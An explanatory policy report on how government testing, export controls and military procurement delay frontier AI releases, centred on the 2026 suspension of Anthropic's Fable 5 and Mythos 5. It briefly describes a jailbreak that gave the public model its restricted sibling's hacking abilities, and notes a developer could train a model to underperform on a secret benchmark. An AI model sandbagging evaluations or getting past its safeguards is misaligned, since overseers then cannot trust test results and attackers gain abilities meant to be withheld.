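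OpenAI said it was postponing the full launch because the government had asked it to. If everything else was ready on 26 June, the request delayed general release by 13 days. But OpenAI continued testing during the preview, and if it would have needed some of that time anyway, the request caused a shorter delay.

OpenAI could in principle have refused the request. But two weeks earlier, the government had issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users, so a company might well feel pressure to comply.

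Altman thought the testing was "not a bad idea", but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI added that such a process should not become permanent, because it would keep useful tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and partners abroad.

The objection has some force, because early access to a powerful model is valuable, and an official who decides which bank or security company gets it first also decides which of its competitors must wait. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

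Officials also have a good reason to take part. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that need better cyber defences. These are unlikely to be an AI company's most profitable customers, so a company choosing alone might leave them until last. The government could address both concerns by publishing the qualifications for a trusted partner and letting any qualified organisation apply.

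### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the order's framework by the deadline of 1 August, and the White House invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. tportal reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they and Meta still had not seen the details of the final framework before the meeting, and that any company outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

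CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Four weeks later, outside experts were still asking the government to publish criteria for trusted partners. The order does not require the agencies to publish test results or name the developers that take part.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the benchmark were public, a developer could train a model to do well on it, or to do badly and stay below the threshold. An attacker could also learn which abilities worry the government most. These are reasons to keep the test questions and the threshold secret, but they don't explain why the public can't know how long each stage lasts or what happens when a developer disagrees with a result. A White House official replied that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, according to Axios as quoted by tportal.

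In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raised the further problem that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. (In the order, "such a determination" could mean the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both.) If the NSA's test has a flaw, no outside expert would be able to notice it.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. It concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but argues that this is manageable because these centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. It is unclear how many days the extra assessment would add to a release.

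The centres also don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, unlike the auditors in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor hired by the company has a reason to keep its client happy, even if it is competent and honest.

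### CAISI's weak legal footing

No statute establishes CAISI. President Biden's administration set up its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, under an executive order in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its priorities. In 2026 it lost a director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days.

A president can therefore redirect or close CAISI without asking Congress. This gives developers less reason to invest in a lasting arrangement with it, and testers who worry about their jobs may hesitate to report unwelcome findings. CAISI has nonetheless kept testing under two very different administrations, and its agreements with developers have grown from two to five. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would need to grant further powers before CAISI could demand a model or stop its release.

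### Who tests first, Washington or London

Until September 2026, American companies routinely gave UK AISI early access to their models. Then the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. Politico first reported the request, which Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* summarises. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

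A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and pointed out that the companies were American. The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders". It also played down the damage and said AISI was still working closely with both companies.

Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also cast doubt on AISI's access to three models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna).

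Running the tests one after the other can delay a model's release. If the Americans take 30 days and the British then take four weeks, the two reviews last 58 days, whereas in parallel they would take 30. But a company that doesn't have to submit to the British test can skip it and avoid the extra 28 days. In a voluntary system, Washington's request is therefore more likely to lead to a skipped test than a late release, and AISI would lose the chance to find something the Americans had overlooked.

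The dispute seems to have been short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, so developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the report without confirmation from the administration or the companies. AISI's December results fit the report, at least for OpenAI, because the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the public versions' safeguards.

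## How governments restrict a technology for national security

CAISI's listed powers do not include stopping a release, but other parts of the US government can restrict access to a technology under laws on patents, exports and satellites. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch.

### What officials weigh

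Many technologies help both a country and its adversaries, so officials have to estimate who would gain more from wider access. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to the engineers who repair them and to the criminals who exploit them. Wider access favours the engineers if they can install repairs quickly. Large cloud companies can usually do this, but small hospitals often can't.

Officials also have to find out what rivals already have, because withholding a technology from a rival that can buy or build an equivalent hurts sellers and users at home without protecting anyone. A restriction also needs a practical way to separate people who are allowed to have the technology from those who aren't. Customs officers can stop a machine at a port. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close an account, but it may not know the account holder's nationality.

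Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, US officials who want to control an emerging technology must consider how far other countries have developed it, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well they would limit its spread. The Act doesn't specify how to weigh these factors. An official who thinks a rival is a year behind could reasonably restrict exports to preserve that lead, while another could conclude from the same evidence that losing sales would hurt American developers more than losing the lead.

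### Secrecy orders, export licences and operating licences

A patent normally makes an invention public, because the inventor has to explain how it works in return for the exclusive right to it. A secrecy order prevents this. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows defence agencies the applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would do harm, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes them.

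About 6,000 secrecy orders on patent applications were in force in the early 2020s, up from about 5,100 in 2010, according to figures the patent office gave the Federation of American Scientists. The office has typically imposed around a hundred new orders a year, while receiving more than half a million applications. Outsiders can rarely judge whether an order was justified, because the invention stays secret. An exception came in 1978, when George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device he had invented. His university protested publicly, and officials withdrew the order within months.

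Secrecy orders probably have little effect on the release of an AI model. They cover only inventions described in patent applications, and AI developers can keep their methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

An export licence is permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. If the rules require a licence for the destination, the exporter applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026),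 BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country, even though nothing has crossed a border. An American laboratory may therefore need a licence before it shows a design to one of its own foreign engineers.

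An operating licence controls how the owner uses a technology, even within the country. A private company that runs an imaging satellite from the United States needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a Commerce Department agency. The licence can limit how detailed the company's images are and let the government order the company to stop photographing an area during a crisis. The government can supervise the operator for as long as the satellite works. Congress had not created a similar licence for AI models by June 2026.

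### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. The public could use Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to block hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

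On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under the letter, the company needed a licence to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign staff at Anthropic's offices in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

For this purpose, a foreign person is roughly anyone without US citizenship or permanent residence, or a company incorporated abroad. A Canadian engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa counted, so blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and many people reach its models through third-party software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns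 companies that an internal tool or automated workflow may pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours and left its older ones running.

The letter did not describe the danger. The reported reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government said a trusted partner had found one that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos, and that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the government's case from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused.

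Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models.

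Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted the suspension lifted. If the results are right, though, the suspension did not deprive attackers of any ability that Amazon's report had demonstrated. An official could reply that the report had exposed a gap in the safeguards of a much stronger model, and that the next person to find a gap might unlock more of the model's abilities. That argument depends on how easily someone could have widened the gap. Anthropic said that nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, and the Commerce Department did not publicly show otherwise.

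On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, despite having weaker safeguards. This order is understandable because Mythos 5 went to a known set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, whereas Fable 5 was for the general public.

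The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

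Customers began regaining access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after almost 19 days without it. According to CNA, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Approving products is a licensing agency's job, but no statute had created such an agency for AI models.

### An order without a published standard

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a lawmaker asked whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order. He said that BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was responsible for assessing models.

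This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have changed its view after a closer look, or officials may have decided that even very strong safeguards were too weak for this model. Outsiders can't tell because no assessment has been published.

In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives had already asked Lutnick for the evidence. They asked whether other public models, including those with open weights, had the same capability, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. A developer needs the last answer most, because without it the company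 can only guess what to fix.

The secrecy also encouraged suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This does not prove the accusation, but a published threshold that applied to every developer would have made it much easier to test.

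The legal basis was uncertain too. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. Fable's users receive answers to their requests but never see its weights. The government might respond that a rival can use distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

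Rozenshtein suggests the government would do better to argue that the model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. But the letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to let BIS control remote access to controlled technology. That bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had the power.

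Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). BIS therefore kept its power without a court ruling on whether that power is legal. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure in Executive Order 14409. A developer that skips the procedure therefore risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

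### Encryption exports and the Bernstein case

An earlier dispute over encryption also ended without a final ruling. Into the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the department whether he needed a licence to publish it, and the department said he did.

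Bernstein sued in 1995. He argued that source code is a form of speech and that making him get a licence first was censorship. A federal judge agreed, and in May 1999 so did two of the three judges on an appeals panel. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The case went back to the lower court, which dismissed it in 2003.

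Bernstein won the main rulings but never got a binding decision from the appeals court. In 2000, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code as speech. It is unclear how much this would help an AI company, because customers of a hosted model receive its answers rather than its code.

For much of the 1990s, encryption rules let American companies easily export only products with short keys, usually 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and every extra bit doubles the number that an attacker may have to try. Netscape offered Americans a version of its browser with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, decrypted a message from the weaker version in eight days with about 120 ordinary workstations.

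By 1999, people abroad, including adversaries, could get strong encryption from suppliers outside the United States. That year, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them strong.

The controls still had an effect. Most people use whatever security comes with their software, and for years American software sold abroad came with weak security. This presumably made much of the world's traffic easier for US intelligence and criminals to read. Export controls can slow the general use of a technology even if they fail to keep it from the people they were meant to stop.

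### When equivalents appear elsewhere

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography years before anyone published them, but the agency kept the work entirely secret. The method lets two people communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret key, and much of the security of online shopping and banking depends on it.

| Idea | At GCHQ | Made public by others | Gap |
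|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages are possible without a shared secret key | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A practical method based on large prime numbers | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Two people can create a shared key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

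GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret until December 1997, about twenty years after outsiders had published the same ideas. Tighter security could not have extended its lead, because the outsiders had come up with the ideas independently. GCHQ seems to have made little practical use of the method during those years, so its secrecy delayed the public benefit and gained Britain little.

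The American government could delay the sale of detailed satellite images by American companies but not by foreign ones. The GeoEye-1 satellite, launched in 2008, could take pictures in which each pixel covered 41 centimetres of ground, but its licence required the operator to reduce the resolution to 50 centimetres for commercial customers. In June 2014, almost six years after the launch, the government let companies sell images at 40 centimetres and promised to allow 25 centimetres after a newer satellite had been in service for six months.

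Images of Israel had a stricter limit. A 1996 law bars American companies from selling more detailed images of the country than foreign companies commonly sell. Officials set the limit at 2 metres and left it there until 2020, even though a French satellite launched in 2011 offered images at about 50 centimetres.

In 2020 NOAA reorganised its satellite licences around the same comparison. A company faces few conditions if customers can already get substantially the same images from a source that the Commerce Department doesn't regulate. If nobody else offers similar images, NOAA can add temporary conditions, normally for one year and at most three. The company then knows why its product is restricted and roughly when the restriction will end, whereas Anthropic knew neither in June 2026.

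The United States briefly had an AI rule with a similar test. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It exempted already published weights and closed models less powerful than the strongest published one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The rule measured power by the number of training operations, which does not reliably show how well a model can hack, but developers could work out in advance whether they needed a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 and replaced it with new controls on advanced chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

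A test of this kind would probably have treated the two Anthropic models differently. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, so limiting it to selected organisations denied attackers a capability they could not get elsewhere. According to Anthropic's evidence, whatever attackers could have obtained from Fable 5 despite its safeguards was nothing new, and the public lost all the model's other uses.

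Whether equivalents are available also depends on what foreign governments allow. Chinese developers have often published their models' weights, which weakens any American restriction on models of similar ability. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry released a draft that would add a range of AI technologies to its export control list. The ministry also required companies to start registering the affected exports at once. If China restricts the release of new weights, American controls could keep more from outsiders than they did in June.

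## How defence testing delays a technology

Armed forces test new equipment before they buy it in large numbers, because soldiers may die if it fails. These tests can take years. Military control can also delay a civilian technology, as it did with GPS. Commercial AI usually reaches the public before the armed forces adopt it.

### Developmental and operational testing

The manufacturer and the government both run developmental tests to help engineers improve a design, and they expect to find faults. Operational testing comes later and checks whether the system works for the people who will use it. U.S. federal law defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable. Equipment is effective if it does its job, and suitable if ordinary units can operate and maintain it. A radar might find every target when its designers run it but be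 unsuitable because a tired crew can't restart it in the rain.

The US Army, Navy and Air Force have their own organisations for operational testing. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to supervise them. The director, a civilian appointed by the president, approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. The director can only advise on developmental testing.

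According to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025), the director must oversee any programme that costs more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars.

### The legal limit on production

Before full production, a weapon usually goes into low-rate initial production. The factory makes small batches, which give testers something to test and let the manufacturer work out how to build the weapon. *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* (10 U.S.C. § 4171) bars a major weapon programme from going beyond this stage until initial operational testing is complete and the director of operational test and evaluation has reported the results to Congress.

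The law requires the department to finish the tests, but the weapon doesn't have to pass them. The department may start full production of a weapon with serious known faults, as long as the director has reported them. This is a weaker check than a medicines regulator's, because the regulator can refuse approval.

Other rules in the same section of the U.S. Code make the tests harder to shorten. The director decides how many units of a major weapon the testers need. The manufacturer's employees may not run the operational tests of a system they worked on, and a computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

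### Why reliability takes so many trials

Suppose the army wants evidence that a missile model works at least 95% of the time. Ten successes in ten firings would be weak evidence, because a model that works only 80% of the time would get the same result about one time in nine.

Testers therefore decide how much risk of a lucky result they will accept. At 90% confidence, they accept a 10% risk. If a missile works with probability *p* and the trials are independent, it works *n* times in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. To demonstrate 95% reliability without a single failure, the testers need enough trials to bring 0.95ⁿ down to 0.10 or less:

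- 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.105, which is slightly too high.
- 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.099, so 45 trials are enough.

For 99% reliability, the same calculation gives 230 trials. If one missile fails, the testers need a longer series to support the same claim:

| Reliability to demonstrate, at 90% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 38 |
| 95% | 45 | 77 |
| 99% | 230 | 388 |

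At two firings a week, 45 trials take about five months and 230 take more than two years. Each firing also uses up a missile.

A missile that only just meets the standard will probably fail this test. If its true reliability is exactly 95%, it has a 10% chance of getting through 45 trials without a failure. Even a missile with 99% reliability has a 64% chance. A manufacturer that wants to pass at the first attempt has to build a missile considerably better than the standard, or ask for a longer test that allows some failures.

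The calculation also assumes that all the trials test the same design under comparable conditions. If the army wants separate evidence for desert, arctic, night and jamming conditions, it needs 45 trials in each, or 180 in total. If the thirtieth missile fails and engineers redesign a part, the earlier successes may be weak evidence of how the new version will perform. In practice, testers save time by combining results from different conditions and reusing developmental data, but they then have to make assumptions about how similar the trials are.

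### The F-35's full-rate production decision

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. The Pentagon planned to decide in December 2019 whether to approve full-rate production. That October, its head of acquisition, Ellen Lord, warned that the decision could slip by up to 13 months. The programme missed the later dates too, and her successor, William LaPlante, approved full-rate production only on 12 March 2024, more than four years late.

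The main cause of delay in the F-35's operational testing was a simulator. Test ranges could not reproduce the large numbers of modern air defences and enemy aircraft that the F-35 might face in a war, so the test plan combined real flights with simulated missions. Lockheed was originally going to provide the simulator, but in 2015 the Pentagon gave the job to a Navy team in Maryland. The team had to model the aircraft and its opponents and show that the model was accurate enough to trust the results. Formal operational testing began in December 2018, but pilots did not finish the 64 required simulated missions until September 2023. The director's report followed in early 2024.

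These delays had little effect on the supply of aircraft. Lockheed delivered 141 F-35s in 2022, when production was still officially "low-rate", and had delivered more than 990 by the time of LaPlante's decision. The Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015.

The limit in section 4171 delayed the formal decision on full production of the F-35 far more than it delayed the aircraft itself. By the time the operational tests were complete, the department had already bought hundreds of aircraft that might need expensive changes. It approved full production even though the fleet was still less reliable and less often available than the services wanted.

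### Twelve years to deliver a weapon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive programmes every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that 79 major programmes were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) found that the average had passed 12 years. It will probably rise further, because several late programmes have not yet set new delivery dates.

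The 12 years in this finding are the whole time to delivery, although an Army Times (2026) headline said the programmes were 12 years behind schedule. The figure doesn't show how much of that time was delay or how much goes on testing.

Programme managers often blame late delivery on problems found in testing. GAO considers testing a "canary in the coal mine" because it reveals that a programme started with unrealistic assumptions about how well the technology would work. If a test finds an engine fault that takes a year to repair, the fault causes the delay, and skipping the test would have left the engine faulty.

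Cutting procedure does not help much if the technology isn't ready. The Pentagon's faster route for new weapons, the "middle tier of acquisition", lets programmes skip many of the usual steps and aims to finish them within five years. Yet GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Eight of those 18 are still on this route, and seven of the eight have technologies that need more development.

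### The dispute over the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to stop any work that the law did not require and to cut its staff. According to figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office had 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 by the following January. (Press reports give other starting figures, as high as 126.)

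Hegseth said redundant work was making it harder to deploy the best weapons quickly, and his department expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Unnamed sources told Defense News that the office was also cut because it had recently decided to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, and officials feared that its oversight would make the project slower and more expensive.

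GAO points out that every month of delay leaves someone in the armed forces relying on older and less capable equipment. Hegseth stated the trade-off openly in a November 2025 speech, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

The argument for independent testers is that everyone else involved has a reason to want good results. The manufacturer wants the contract, the programme manager wants to meet the schedule, and the service wants its new weapon. A tester who gains nothing from success is more likely to report a fault while there is still time to fix it. Undetected faults stay in the weapon, so the risk that Hegseth wants to accept during acquisition can become operational risk for the troops who receive it.

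The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the cuts do not explain the whole fall. But by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active efforts in the middle tier, and its staff told GAO that the services could use that tier to avoid operational tests. Staff also said they had more programmes to assess, sometimes in fields they did not know well. GAO reported that their access to test data was disrupted for about two months after one support contract was halted. It warned of a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case of this.

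The cuts will probably not save much time on major programmes. By law, the director must still approve their operational test plans, which could take longer with a smaller staff. GAO recommends involving testers from the start of a programme, testing in repeated short cycles and getting users' opinions throughout. This would reveal problems earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in GAO's 2025 report, partly accepted five and rejected one.

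Outsiders now have less evidence for judging the dispute. By August 2026 DOT&E had removed its annual reports from public view, although the law requires it to publish them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) relays the official explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That danger is plausible, but the department could publish the reports without the sensitive details. Two Democratic members of Congress have demanded an explanation.

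### GPS and its degraded civilian signal

The public had to wait for accurate GPS because the military owned the system. The Defense Department launched the first GPS satellite in 1978. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilians free use of the system.

The civilian GPS signal was more accurate than the US military had expected, and an enemy could have used it to guide weapons. From 1990 the Department of Defense deliberately added errors to it, a practice called Selective Availability. Civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres, while military receivers could remove the errors with a secret key. During the Gulf War, American forces had too few military receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones, so the department temporarily turned off the errors.

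GPS became fully operational in 1995. In March 1996 President Clinton announced that he intended to end Selective Availability, the errors the military deliberately added to the civilian signal, within ten years, and that from 2000 the president would decide each year whether to continue it. The errors were meanwhile becoming less useful, because a station at a precisely known location can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations to correct the errors for ships.

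President Clinton ended the deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal on the night of 1 May 2000. Within hours, civilian accuracy improved from about 100 metres to between 10 and 20 metres, without a new satellite or receiver. By then, the armed forces had shown that they could deny the signal to an enemy in one region and leave it working elsewhere.

That demonstration was probably the test that mattered most to civilians. The military already knew that GPS worked, but it would not give up its old way of keeping the accurate signal from an enemy until it had another. The public waited almost five years after GPS became fully operational for the accurate signal. Because this was a security restriction, like the limits on satellite images, faster operational testing of GPS would not have ended it sooner.

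### Commercial AI reaches the public first

The military does not own the leading AI models, and it often gets them after ordinary customers do. In December 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) launched GenAI.mil, which gives its three million personnel access to commercial models, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The department says more than 1.6 million people used the platform in its first six months.

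ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform more than three years after its public launch. OpenAI had expected it to arrive in early July, as Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. The Pentagon approved it for unclassified work about eight weeks later, on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes as months of security testing. xAI's model, Grok, arrived the same day. Only the military had to wait, because the public could use both products throughout.

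In May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks for more sensitive work, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

Hegseth wants the military to adopt new models much faster. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he ordered officials to arrange with suppliers for the military to use the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Ability to meet this target will be a main criterion when the department buys models. Because the 30 days start at public release, the policy gives the department no reason to ask a company to delay its launch.

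The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow security approvals. A new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. It cannot waive section 4171, which is statutory, but that section covers major weapon programmes and would not normally apply to a chatbot subscription. The department can therefore choose to shorten most of the testing that a commercial model gets before soldiers use it.

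Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true for a program that summarises documents, where a person can check the result and mistakes usually do little harm, but it is much harder to defend for a model that recommends targets. The strategy's general instruction to move quickly also covers AI for "battle management and decision support", including decisions about the use of force.

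Security testing also leaves much of an operational tester's work undone, because it mainly checks whether a system protects its data and resists attack. A model could pass and still give a logistics officer a confident wrong answer about how much fuel a unit has left. To find out how often this happens and whether officers notice, testers would have to watch representative users do realistic work. At two exercises a week, 45 would take about five months, and by then the department could have replaced the model several times under the 30-day policy. Automated tests can run thousands of trials in a day, but they show less about how people respond to the model's mistakes. A sensible compromise would be to repeat the automated tests for every new version and the exercises only when a model changes substantially or is used for more dangerous work.

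The department can also stop using a model that remains on sale to other customers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

The military's own testing would delay a commercial model's public release if the developer built the model for the armed forces first, or agreed not to sell it until they had approved it. Neither is the case under the arrangements for GenAI.mil. Defence agencies can still affect public release through security reviews, such as the NSA's determination that a model is a covered frontier model.

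## How commercial preparation and pricing affect the release date

A model that has passed its safety tests may still be too slow, unreliable or expensive to sell. Developers can do much of the work of turning it into a product while the tests are running, so this does not always delay the release.

### From a trained model to a product

Customers need a model to work nearly every time, especially on long tasks, while a demonstration has to work only once and the presenter can pick the best attempt. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it finishes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it does so about 95% of the time. Engineers may therefore spend weeks removing errors that hardly anyone would notice in a short conversation.

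A company also has to balance how fast the model answers against serving cost, which is what the company pays to run the model for customers. A chip is more efficient when it handles many requests together, but each customer then waits longer for an answer. The company can instead train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the large one, and sell that.

The company also needs enough computing capacity. If a new model uses twice as much computing power per request as the old one and 30% of requests move to it, the company needs 30% more capacity to answer the same number of requests. It can't buy that much at short notice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and pays more per unit when it has to rent extra for a short time.

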